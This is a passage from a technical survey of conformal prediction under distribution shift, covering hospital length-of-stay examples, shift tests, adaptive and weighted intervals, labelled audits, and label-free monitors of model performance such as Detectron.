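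A simplified argument shows why such a test must fail. Suppose stays have doubled since January for every kind of patient, and one of the inputs is a very precise blood measurement. The same records can arise in the following way without any change in the relation between inputs and stays.

1. Divide the range of the measurement into a billion equally likely cells, and toss a coin for each cell to mark it "short" or "long".
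2. In both periods, patients in short cells have ordinary stays and patients in long cells have stays twice as long.
3. Before January, almost all patients happened to come from short cells. Since January, almost all have come from long cells.

Under this explanation only the inputs have changed, so the test is allowed to raise an alarm at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 patients, the chance that any two share a cell is about 0.05%. If none do, each coin affects at most one patient, and the measurements look as random as they would without the coins. Averaged over all coin tosses, the records therefore have almost the same distribution as if stays had really doubled. This means the test's power to detect a real doubling is almost equal to its average false-alarm rate over all these explanations, which is at most 5%. The remaining difference can be made arbitrarily small by using smaller cells.

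A test could look for one particular pattern of short and long cells, but it cannot rule out every pattern. Shah and Peters also prove that some violations of conditional independence are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every distribution that satisfies it, so the difficulty is not just that some violations are tiny. In the hospital example, the average over all patterns of cells resembles a real doubling of stays, so no single pattern needs to.

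The argument requires that patients almost never share the same inputs. If the only input is whether a patient has a fever, the hospital can compare infection rates before and after January separately for patients with and without a fever. Shah and Peters make the same point about variables with only two values. But even when each input has few possible values, patients may rarely share the same combination. Six inputs with ten possible values each can combine in a million ways, so a hospital with a few thousand patients will see few exact repeats.

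### Assumptions that make a test possible

A patient's length of stay would not plausibly depend on which of a billion tiny cells a blood measurement falls into. A test can work if we rule out this kind of dependence, for example by assuming that similar patients have similar stays.

Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on this kind of smoothness. Applied to the hospital, it uses each patient's inputs to predict the length of stay and the probability that the patient comes from the later period. It multiplies the two prediction errors for each patient and checks whether the products average zero. If later patients stay longer than earlier patients with the same inputs, the average is positive.

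For the test to be valid, the two predictions must approach the true conditional averages quickly enough. Roughly, the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than $1/n$ for $n$ patients. Shah and Peters consider this condition fairly mild, as suitable regression methods can meet it assuming only that the true averages do not change too abruptly with the inputs. No regression method could meet it in the example with a billion cells, where the average stay jumps from one cell to the next.

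The test checks for changes in the average label, so it can miss a change that only makes stays more variable. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it performed well when the average label had shifted, but it lost power in a scenario that changed both the variability of the labels and the effect of one input.

*A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) instead relies on the density ratio.

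1. Use part of the data from both periods to estimate the density ratio of the inputs and, separately, how much more probable each label was in the old period than in the new one, given the inputs. The second estimate serves as the score.
2. Take $K$ new cases that were not part of the first step, and compare each with its own batch of old cases. Weight the cases by the density ratio to obtain a weighted p-value for each new case.
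3. Calculate the average $\bar U$ of the $K$ p-values, and raise an alarm if $\sqrt{12K}\,(0.5-\bar U)$ exceeds 1.645, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

The separate batches keep the p-values independent. If only the inputs have changed and the weights are right, the p-values are uniform and average 0.5. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the new labels tend to be less probable under the old relation, and the average falls below 0.5. With 100 new cases, an average of 0.45 gives a statistic of 1.73, which is high enough to trigger an alarm.

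Hu and Lei prove that the false-alarm rate approaches 5% as the samples grow, provided that the density ratio does not vary too much and the error in its estimate shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt K$. They therefore recommend using most of the new cases to estimate the ratio and only a small share for the test. The score can be wrong without increasing the false-alarm rate. If the score is also accurate, the power approaches 100% against any fixed change in the relation between inputs and labels.

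This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the assumption about the density ratio rules out the example with a billion cells. In that example, the ratio jumps between very small and very large values from one cell to the next, and no classifier could learn this pattern from a thousand patients. If the operator knows that the distribution of inputs has not changed, the test doesn't need to estimate the density ratio and is valid without this assumption. An unchanged distribution also rules out the example, which requires patients to come from different cells in the two periods.

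A poor estimate of the ratio can cause too many false alarms. Hu and Lei tried four estimation methods in simulations with five inputs. Random forests, a common machine-learning method, failed to keep the false-alarm rate near 5% in all four models tested. On a dataset of superconductors with 81 inputs, Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with several tests that use density ratios. Changing how the ratio was estimated improved the false-alarm rates considerably.

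Hu and Lei suggest measuring how well a classifier distinguishes old inputs from new ones on held-out cases, and treating the test with caution if the classifier's error rate is high. A high error rate can come from a poor estimate of the ratio, but it can also occur because the inputs have barely changed, in which case even a perfect estimate leaves the classifier wrong almost half the time.

Finding out whether coverage has fallen is easier than finding out why. An operator who uses weighted intervals and has labels for a random sample of new cases can count how many fall outside their intervals, and this count is valid even if the weights are wrong.

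## Guarantees that do not depend on detecting the change

An operator who may learn of a change too late, or never, can use intervals whose guarantee still holds after the change. Any such guarantee must replace exchangeability with another requirement. Some methods assume that the population has changed by no more than a stated amount. Adaptive conformal inference assumes nothing about the data but needs a label after each prediction. In a labelled audit, the operator replaces the old calibration set with a new one from the current population.

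### A limit on the loss of coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a lower bound on coverage that holds for any data, exchangeable or not. The operator gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new case has weight 1. Recent cases usually get more weight than old ones. The margin then comes from the weighted scores, as in weighted conformal prediction, but the weights depend on a case's age and not on a density ratio. Coverage is at least

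$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde w_i\, d_{TV}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big).$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ is the weight of case $i$ divided by the total weight, $R(Z)$ is the list of prediction errors for the calibration cases and the new case, $R(Z^i)$ is the same list after swapping case $i$ with the new case, and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the list's distribution, so every distance is zero and coverage is at least 90%, as usual. For independent cases, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case.

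Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled patients, the most recent of whom has just gone home, and the population drifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation from one patient to the next. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of 10 percentage points, so the hospital can count on only 80% coverage. If each patient instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, the loss is at most

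$$\frac{2\times 0.0001}{1-0.99}=0.02,$$

and coverage is at least 88%. The price is a noisier margin, because the weights now add up to about 100 instead of 1,000. Faster decay would reduce the loss further, but with a factor of 0.89 the new patient's own share of the weight exceeds 10% and the interval becomes infinite.

The bound is much weaker just after an abrupt change. If the population changed completely $k$ patients ago and has been stable since, the loss of coverage is at most $0.99^k$, which is 37 percentage points after 100 patients and 5 after 300. In simulations with two abrupt changes, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal intervals covered 83.5% of labels on average, while weighted intervals covered 88.4% and were about 14% wider.

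Coverage may fall only slightly even when the data are far from exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no label whose probability of being "yes" alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. If it alternates between 51% and 49%, coverage is at least 86%, yet a long enough record would almost certainly show that the sequence is not exchangeable.

### Why nobody can look up the distance

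The bound uses distances between distributions of errors, and computing an error requires a label. In the earlier example of doubled noise, the distance between the old and new error distributions is about 0.32, but by the two-worlds argument it cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

The true loss of coverage in that example is 31 points, which is close to the total variation distance. Correia and Louizos (2025) point out in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that when all the calibration cases come from one old distribution, as they do here, coverage changes by at most this distance, rather than twice it. They also consider the distance impractical to estimate from samples when the densities are unknown.

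Unlabelled data can show that an assumed limit on the distribution shift is too low, but cannot confirm that the limit holds. The joint distribution of inputs and labels has moved at least as far as the distribution of inputs alone, so if the inputs have moved by 0.2, an assumed limit of 0.1 on the joint distribution is wrong. Recent labels would help to confirm a limit, but an operator who has them can count how often the prediction sets miss the true label, and so needs the bound less.

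Barber and colleagues recommend the method when the operator has some prior knowledge of how the data change. They argue that qualitative knowledge, such as expecting gradual drift, will often be enough to choose the weights. They leave open whether a method could determine from the data if coverage is likely to hold.

### Intervals that allow for a stated amount of shift

An operator can widen the intervals in advance to avoid a loss of coverage. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method of this kind by Cauchois and colleagues. It assumes that the new distribution lies within a chosen distance of the old one, measured by an f-divergence such as total variation or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method replaces the error level $\alpha$ with a smaller one that keeps coverage at 90% for every distribution within that distance.

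A shift of at most 0.05 in total variation can lower coverage by at most 5 percentage points, so the operator aims for 95% on the old population to guarantee at least 90% on the new one. If errors in the old population are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the margins are as follows.

| Assumed limit on the shift | Coverage needed on old patients | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.64σ |
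| 0.05 | 95% | 1.96σ |
| 0.08 | 98% | 2.33σ |
| 0.099 | 99.9% | 3.29σ |
| 0.10 | 100% | infinite |

The margin grows slowly at first and then without limit as the shift approaches 0.10, because a shift of that size could give a tenth of all patients an arbitrarily long stay. Doubling the noise is a shift of 0.32, so an operator who allowed for it this way would have to report infinite intervals, even though a margin of 3.29σ would be enough for that particular change.

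The choice of distance therefore matters as much as the amount of shift allowed. Doubled noise has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.81 from the old errors. Covering 90% under every shift of that size requires a margin of about 4.4σ, which is finite but wider than doubled noise alone requires.

In both versions the operator has to supply the limit. Gibbs and Candès note that in this setting there are no data for estimating the size of the shift. If the limit is too small, coverage can fall below 90% without any warning. If it is too large, every patient gets an unnecessarily wide interval.

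### Bounds from optimal transport

Total variation does not account for how far the errors move. If the prediction error for every stay grew by one minute, total variation could be large, although coverage would hardly change. Optimal transport measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, so small movements add little. For scores, the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the average distance they have to move.

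Correia and Louizos use it to bound the total coverage gap, which is the difference between coverage on the old and new populations averaged over all error levels from 0 to 1. Their simplest bound is

$$\text{total coverage gap}\le \Big(\max_s p(s)\Big)\,W_1,$$

where $p$ is the density of the calibration scores. For doubled normal noise, the right-hand side is about 64 points and the true total gap is about 20. They also prove a tighter bound from the cumulative distributions of the scores, which is exact in this example.

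An operator most needs to know how far coverage of the 90% intervals has fallen, which neither figure gives. It has fallen by 31 points, 1.5 times the average drop over all levels. Correia and Louizos also give bounds for a single level, but they use the average because it works better for their main purpose, learning new weights for the calibration cases.

Both bounds need labels from the new population. For classification, Correia and Louizos also derive a bound that needs no labels. The model gives a score to every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. Replacing the unknown scores with these two extremes gives limits that hold whatever the labels are. These limits can be very wide, as with the earlier classifier, whose coverage could lie between 8% and 98%.

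To narrow the range, Correia and Louizos propose replacing the lowest score with the score of a label drawn from the model's own probabilities, and the highest with the score of a label drawn at random. The true scores usually lay between these two in their experiments, but this is not guaranteed. It would fail for a confident model that is wrong more often than random guessing, and detecting that failure would require labels.

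*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) assumes that label frequencies stay the same, that inputs within each class move by at most a distance $\rho$, and that the model's scores change by at most $L$ times as much as the inputs. No score can then move by more than $L\rho$, so adding $L\rho$ to the threshold would preserve coverage. The amount added is proportional to the assumed shift, and the threshold never becomes infinite.

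Their own method has no labels from the new population, so it calibrates on the model's predictions as if they were the true labels. Coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha-\ell-L\rho,$$

where $\ell$ is the model's average loss on old data, counting errors and near-errors. With a loss of 0.05 and $L\rho=0.10$, a 90% target guarantees 75%. Siahkali and colleagues treat $\rho$ as known beforehand, which they consider natural where physics limits the disturbance, as it may for a sensor. An operator can check such a limit against the specifications of the instrument, but a check against the data would require the class of each new input.

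In their experiments, the researchers use a variant that replaces the predicted label with a random one when the model is uncertain, which enlarges the sets. The table shows results for 100 kinds of image and a target of 80%, as they alter the images and add more noise.

| Noise level | Old calibration set | Predicted and random labels | True labels from the new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% coverage, 4.5 labels per set | 93%, 15.2 | 80%, 5.8 |
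| 0.5 | 67%, 5.0 | 92%, 22.1 | 80%, 10.3 |
| 0.7 | 56%, 5.0 | 86%, 24.6 | 80%, 17.1 |

At the lowest noise level, the variant that does not use true labels produced sets more than twice as large as those produced with true labels. Larger sets did not guarantee coverage, and on handwritten digits with the strongest noise, the same variant covered only 53% of labels.

### Adjusting the intervals after each label

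Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, needs no limit on the shift. It treats the error level as a dial and turns it after every label:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the level used for prediction $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. The step size $\gamma$ sets how fast the level changes. With a target of 10% and the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, each miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

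The guarantee follows from the fact that the level cannot run away. If it falls below 0, the next interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the next set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. But its total movement is $\gamma$ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, so this difference is limited too. After $T$ predictions,

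$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With a starting level of 0.1 and 10,000 predictions, the right-hand side is $0.905/50$, so the average miss rate is within about 1.8 percentage points of 10%. After 1,000 predictions, the bound is about 18 percentage points. The bound holds for every possible sequence of data, including one chosen by an adversary.

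Instead of exchangeability, the guarantee assumes that each label, or at least whether the prediction was a hit or a miss, is known before the next prediction. An operator can easily check this, but the guarantee is weaker. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as coverage on average over the stream, which allows long periods of poor coverage. By the same argument as above, any stretch of predictions can contain up to 202 more misses than expected, so the miss rate could be 30% for 1,000 patients in a row without violating the guarantee.

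The average also does not show whether the intervals are useful. A rule that ignores the data could achieve a miss rate of exactly 10% by giving nine of every ten patients an infinite interval and the tenth an empty one.

Adaptive conformal inference can itself drift towards such behaviour. Suppose the noise doubles and the hospital keeps its old calibration set. The correct margin is now 3.29σ, which corresponds to a level of 0.1%. If we ignore random fluctuations, the level falls from 10% to 1% within about 85 labels, and the miss rate drops from 41% to 20%. But near 0.1%, a single miss takes the level to −0.35%, and at least the next seven patients get infinite intervals. A smaller step or a calibration set with recent patients would reduce the problem, though a smaller step also slows the response to the next change.

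Gibbs and Candès also studied coverage at a single moment, under stronger assumptions. They assumed that the population switches between hidden states and that the process as a whole is stationary. The mean squared deviation of the miss rate from its target then has a bound with two parts, one that grows with how much the correct level changes between predictions and one that grows with the step size. Suppose the miss rate changes by at most one percentage point for each point of change in the level, and the correct level moves by 0.01 points per prediction on average. Even with the best step size, the bound allows a typical deviation of 12 points. An operator can't verify from a finite record that the process is stationary.

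### Late and partial feedback

The hospital learns the length of stay days after the prediction. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses the case where each label arrives $\tau$ predictions late. Its update splits the stream into $\tau$ separate sequences. With a delay of five, predictions 1, 6, 11 and so on share one level, and predictions 2, 7, 12 and so on share another. Each sequence has the ordinary guarantee but uses only one label in $\tau$, so the bound on the average miss rate grows in proportion to the delay. At ten patients a day, a delay of three days makes $\tau=30$, and after 10,000 patients the bound is 54 points instead of 1.8.

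Most of this increase comes from splitting the stream. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) instead updates the level whenever a label arrives and discards labels more than $D$ rounds late. The delay then multiplies only the terms of the bound that contain the step size. The same reasoning applied to the hospital's single stream gives $(0.9+30\times0.005)/50$, or about 2.1 points.

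Labels that arrive late may be uninformative about current patients even when the long-run average is good. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the errors' memory, the time over which past errors help to predict new ones. If each error retains 99% of the previous one, errors 40 steps apart have a correlation of 0.67, but if it retains 60%, the correlation is practically zero. In their simulations, the ratio of delay to memory predicted the quality of the intervals well for errors of this kind, but less well when only the spread of the errors varied over time. The ratio cannot be calculated for an abrupt change, which has no such memory.

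*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives the stricter guarantee that the share of misses so far never exceeds the target. With a 10% target, no miss is allowed among the first nine predictions, so their intervals must be infinite. The method handles a delay of $d$ predictions by running $d+1$ copies. With a delay of 30, each of the 31 copies starts with nine infinite intervals, so the first 279 intervals are infinite.

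Other work deals with labels that never arrive. Some feedback is lost when an operator cannot track every prediction until its outcome is known, so *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) chooses which predictions to follow and for how long. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lets the system request labels for only some cases. Its regret, meaning how much worse it does in total than a benchmark, is at most a multiple of $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ predictions. The bound on regret per prediction therefore shrinks as $T$ grows, but halving it takes eight times as many predictions. If labels can be up to 27 predictions late, running 27 copies of the method triples the bound.

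In a third setting, the system learns the true label only if the prediction set contains it. Earlier methods for such partial feedback assumed independent cases from one distribution, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), which drops that assumption. In this setting, a missing label still shows that the set did not contain the true label. The hospital that tests only patients whose set includes "infected" has less information, because an untested patient's set may or may not contain the true label, and adaptive conformal inference would need to know which to update.

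### A stricter measure than the average

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, replace the long-run average with a measure that useless intervals cannot satisfy. At each step they take the coverage probability given everything that has happened so far, and add up its distances from the target:

$$\text{regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\Big[\big|P(Y_t\in C_t\mid\text{past})-(1-\alpha)\big|\Big],$$

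where $C_t$ is the prediction set for label $Y_t$. The rule with nine infinite intervals and one empty one is 10 points too high nine times and 90 points too low once. It therefore has a regret of 1.8 for every ten predictions, an average error of 18 points, although its long-run miss rate is perfect.

Their method for models trained on separate data monitors the scores for drift and renews the calibration set when it detects any. It relies on detection, but the guarantee already accounts for late detection. Liang and colleagues prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method can achieve lower regret in the worst case, both for abrupt changes and for gradual drift.

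The method replaces exchangeability with the assumption that cases are independent, though their distribution may change. Admissions during an influenza wave could violate this assumption. A hospital could check for correlation between successive errors, but finding none would not prove independence. The method also needs each case's label before it makes the next prediction.

### Buying labels from the new population

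An operator without a steady flow of labels can pay for a labelled audit, in which someone determines the true labels for a sample of current cases. The operator then uses those labels to set new thresholds. Han and colleagues analyse an audit that aims for 90% coverage within every class.

The audit uses a binomial tolerance limit, a technique that dates from the 1930s and 1940s. Suppose it has $m$ labelled cases from one class. Each has a 90% chance of scoring below the true 90% point of that class's scores, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The audit sorts the scores and picks the $k$th smallest as the threshold, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

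$$P\big(\text{Bin}(m,0.9)\ge k\big)\le\delta_c.$$

The threshold is too low only if at least $k$ of the scores fell below the true 90% point, which has probability at most $\delta_c$. Han and colleagues set $\delta_c=0.1/(2K)$ for 90% confidence in all $K$ classes together, which is 0.005 for ten classes.

Even the largest of a class's $m$ scores is too low a threshold with probability $0.9^m$. This falls below 0.005 only when $m$ reaches 51, so the audit needs at least 51 labels per class, or 510 in total, to return a finite threshold for every class. For a class with fewer labels, it returns an infinite threshold, which is valid but puts that class in every set. Dividing the permitted error by $K$ instead of $2K$ would still give valid thresholds and reduce the minimum to 44 labels per class.

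A finite threshold may still be much too high. With 51 labels it is the largest score, which covers about 98% of the class on average. With 500 labels per class, typical coverage is about 93%. To bring all thresholds within $\varepsilon$ of their ideal values, the number of labels must grow in proportion to

$$\frac{K\log K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and going from 10 to 100 classes takes 20 times as many. Han and colleagues prove that, if the scores are not too sparse near the ideal threshold, no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate.

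These counts also hold only if the operator can choose cases by their true class, which is often unknown before the audit. If a disease affects 1% of patients, finding 51 patients with it in a random sample takes about 5,100 labels.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use one part of the labelled audit sample to train a second model that predicts whether the original model is right, and calibrate on the rest. If the original model predicts "not infected" and the second model gives this a 70% chance of being correct, the combined probabilities are 70% for "not infected" and 30% for "infected". Prediction sets then grow for patients on whom the original model has become unreliable.

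Average coverage is guaranteed however poor the second model is, because the calibration cases come from the same population as the new ones. For a 90% target, nine calibration cases are enough for a finite threshold, whereas the other audit needs 510 labels for ten classes. But this guarantee averages over classes and over possible audit samples, so it can hold even if a rare class is never covered. Han and colleagues guarantee coverage for every class, with 90% confidence that it holds for the particular thresholds obtained.

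Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that guarantees coverage among patients for whom the second model predicts low reliability. For patients on whom the original model is actually unreliable, the guarantee weakens as the second model misclassifies more patients. If these patients make up 20% of the total and the second model misclassifies 2% of all patients, the guaranteed coverage falls by $1.1\times0.02/0.2$, or 11 points, to 79%.

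Both audits require the audited cases to represent those the model will be applied to next, but they assume nothing about how the population changed before the labels were collected. The operator can ensure that the sample is random, but cannot check that the population will stay the same afterwards. If a new viral strain arrives the day after the audit, the new thresholds will be out of date just as the original ones were.

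Gradual drift weakens the guarantee more slowly. If the population changes by at most 0.0001 in total variation per patient, average coverage may have fallen by as much as 5 points after 500 patients. At ten labels a day, collecting the 510 labels for a ten-class audit takes 51 days, even if the classes are equally common and every label is immediate. If a hospital's patients change noticeably every month, it would be setting its thresholds using data from a mixture of populations, the oldest of which it no longer serves.

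## How monitors performed in experiments with known shifts

Researchers can test a monitor by choosing the shift themselves and hiding the true labels from the monitor. They can then check each alarm against the model's actual loss of coverage or accuracy. The experiments with prediction sets for images measured coverage directly, while those with other monitors measured accuracy or the size of the model's errors. These are weaker evidence about coverage because a classifier's prediction sets may contain several labels and can still include the right one when its accuracy falls.

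### How far coverage fell on image benchmarks

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, calibrated 90% prediction sets on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of objects, and then applied them to sketches of the same categories. Coverage on the sketches was 64% for sets built by adding labels in order of probability until their total reached a threshold, and only 38% for sets that included every label whose own probability was above a threshold.

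Practitioners might well prefer the second kind because it reaches the same coverage with smaller sets on the original photographs. Yilmaz and Heckel observe that methods with smaller sets tend to lose more coverage under a shift. Choosing a method by its set size before deployment can therefore favour the one that loses more coverage afterwards.

In the Living-17 benchmark, the categories stay the same but the breeds within them change, which is a subtler shift than one from photographs to sketches. For example, the domestic cats are tiger cats and Egyptian cats in the calibration data, but Persian and Siamese cats in the new data. Prediction sets with a 90% coverage target contained the correct category for 68% of the new images.

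The classifiers in these experiments are several generations old, and better ones may lose less coverage. But both Han, Qu and colleagues and Siahkali and colleagues still found losses of more than 20 percentage points in the 2026 experiments described earlier.

### Recalibrating with unlabelled images

Yilmaz and Heckel also tried to restore coverage without labels from the new population. Their method looks for a stricter target on the old images that would give 90% coverage on the new ones.

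1. For each new image, record the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any label. Find the value that 10% of the new images fall below, say 0.40.
2. Count how many of the old images fall below the same value. Suppose it is 4%.
3. Recalibrate on the old labelled images with an error level of 4% instead of 10%. The threshold now covers 96% of the old images, and the sets are larger.

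The method makes a second estimate from the images with the highest confidence, and uses the smaller of the two error levels. In tests on ImageNet and on benchmarks like Living-17, it closed most, and sometimes all, of the gap between actual and target coverage. Yilmaz and Heckel compared it with regression models trained to predict the right threshold from 90 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet. The regression models helped less, and not consistently.

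This success is consistent with the proof that inputs alone cannot determine coverage, because the method also assumes that confidence and coverage fall together. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that the method works in a simple model where this assumption holds. Each input has one feature that always reveals the label and another that usually agrees with the label but can mislead the classifier. The shift changes only how often the second feature is misleading. Low confidence and misses both occur among the misleading cases, so they become more or less common together. Because the first feature always determines the label, the distribution of labels given the inputs never changes, which makes this a case of covariate shift.

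If the inputs stay the same and only the labels change, both estimates remain at 10% and the method doesn't change the threshold. The problem is worse if the classifier becomes more confident on unfamiliar images, because fewer new images then have low confidence and the method raises the error level and shrinks the sets, even if coverage has already fallen.

Overconfidence did affect one experiment. Yilmaz and Heckel tested a network trained on images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and infographics, and used infographics as the new population. The network was very confident about almost every image, so the estimate from the most confident images was useless by itself. The combined method still closed a considerable part of the gap. Weighted conformal prediction did better when labelled images in all six styles were available for calibration, and slightly worse when only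 photographs were.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

That method adapts an earlier one by Garg and colleagues, called average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data.

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled cases from the old population. Suppose it is 12%.
2. Find the confidence level that 12% of those cases fall below, say 0.63.
3. Count how many of the new cases fall below 0.63. If 21% do, the estimated accuracy is 79%.

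The number of cases below the threshold has to match the number of errors, but they don't have to be the same cases. Using the average confidence as the accuracy estimate is more demanding, because it is correct only if the stated probabilities are right on the new data. A network's probabilities usually become inaccurate after a shift, even if they were accurate on the old data.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and language datasets with artificial corruption, new subpopulations and shifts from real applications. Its estimates of a model's accuracy were 2 to 4 times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method doesn't raise an alarm, so the experiments didn't measure detection or false-alarm rates, and an operator would have to decide how low the estimate may fall before acting. It also doesn't estimate coverage for prediction sets with more than one label.

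The unstated assumption is that the threshold from the old data is still right for the new data. The earlier example with two classes and one measurement shows how this can fail. The classifier's confidence is lowest near its cut-off at 1.10. The method sets the threshold at a confidence of about 70%, because 7.0% of source cases fall below it, which matches the source error rate. In the target, 18.5% of cases fall below the threshold, so the method estimates an error rate of 18.5%. The true rate is 13.7% under covariate shift and 27.9% under label shift, so the estimate is wrong in both cases. The method's implicit assumption about the shift therefore differs from both covariate shift and label shift.

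### A second model that predicts errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the miss-rate test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to need no labels after deployment, by replacing the true errors with predictions from a second model.

1. Train the second model on labelled cases to predict from the inputs how large the first model's error will be.
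2. On other labelled cases, choose one cut-off that defines a large true error and another for the predicted error. The monitor flags every case above the second cut-off. Amoukou and colleagues choose the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.
3. In deployment, measure the share of cases that the monitor flags, and subtract the share of false flags found in step 2.
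4. Raise an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the share of correctly flagged large errors before deployment.

Suppose the monitor flags 100 of 1,000 labelled cases, and 85 of those have large errors. After deployment it flags 180 of every 1,000. Subtracting 15 for false flags leaves 165, almost twice the original 85. The monitor raises an alarm once there are enough cases to allow for sampling error.

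The second model can be fairly poor at predicting errors and still be useful, because the monitor only has to separate large errors from small ones. In experiments with four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, the model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. After the shift, its flags still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and false flags almost always made up less than 25% of the total.

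Amoukou and colleagues created 7,273 shifts by removing certain kinds of cases from the training data and gradually reintroducing them in deployment. They also tested monitors on US census data, where models trained on one state's 2014 data predicted whether people in other states earned more than $50,000 a year from 2014 to 2018. The table compares their monitor with a simpler one that tracks the average predicted error. Both sets of experiments measured errors rather than coverage.

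| Data | Monitor | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four datasets, created shifts | Flagged cases | 83% | 11% |
| Four datasets, created shifts | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| Census, other states and years | Flagged cases | 48% | 2% |
| Census, other states and years | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

In the first set of experiments, a shift counted as harmful if the same kind of monitor would have raised an alarm with access to the true labels. This made 2,971 shifts harmful for the monitor of flagged cases and 1,218 for the monitor of average error, so the 83% and 67% refer to different sets of shifts. These percentages show how much each monitor loses by not having labels, which is not quite the same as how much harm it misses.

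The detection rate was much lower on the census data. The created shifts change which cases arrive but not the relation between inputs and labels, so the second model's predictions of where the errors are remain useful. In the census data, the relation between a person's characteristics and income can also change between states and years, which may explain part of the drop. The rate may also be lower because any increase in error counted as harmful on the census data, so some of the missed shifts may have done little damage. When the monitor did raise an alarm, it did so about 430 cases after the shift on average.

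The false-alarm guarantee requires that false flags make up no larger a share of all cases in deployment than in calibration. Amoukou and colleagues checked this with the hidden labels and found that it was true in only about half of their experiments. In the other half, the share had usually grown by less than 1 percentage point, too little to cause many false alarms. An operator without labels can't make this check. For example, if a hospital began to admit patients whose stays look hard to predict but are predicted well by the model, the share of false flags would rise and the monitor could raise a false alarm.

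The assumption limits only false alarms. Because the second model sees only inputs, the monitor still misses any change that affects only the labels.

The version in the table also counts only the large errors that the second model flags. These can increase while unflagged ones decrease, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that large errors have become more common overall. Amoukou and colleagues have another version that tests the overall share of large errors. Only 0.4% of its alarms on the census data were false, but it detected far fewer harmful shifts in both sets of experiments, and none in the house prices.

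### Monitors based on disagreement

Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a second classifier to agree with the original model on the training data and disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. If the second classifier can do both, the training data do not determine the right predictions for the new data, and Detectron classifies the shift as harmful.

Amoukou and colleagues compared Detectron with their own monitor on a health dataset. The first 1,300 cases had no shift, so every alarm from a batch of 100 or 1,000 cases was false. Their monitor raised no false alarms. Detectron raised 1,126 in 1,700 trials with batches of 100 cases, and 1,493 with batches of 1,000.

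| Cases in the batch | Detectron: detected | Detectron: false alarms among all alarms | Flagged cases: detected | Flagged cases: false alarms among all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 60% | 63% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

Detectron's high detection rate is less impressive given its false alarms. In the experiments with four datasets, 41% of the shifts were harmful. If the proportion was similar here, a monitor that always raised an alarm would detect every harmful shift, and 59% of its alarms would be false, which is close to Detectron's result. This result comes from only one dataset, and the developers of a competing method made the comparison.

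Amoukou and colleagues also explain how Detectron can fail. Suppose the original classifier makes no errors, and the new cases lie in a region with no training data. Many boundaries fit the training data equally well, so the second classifier can disagree with the first throughout the new region, even though the first is correct. Detectron assumes that a prediction is likely to be wrong if the training data don't determine it. It can also miss a change if the labels change but the inputs still resemble the training inputs, because a classifier that matches the training data can then disagree with the original on few of the new cases.

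### Forecasts whose labels overlap

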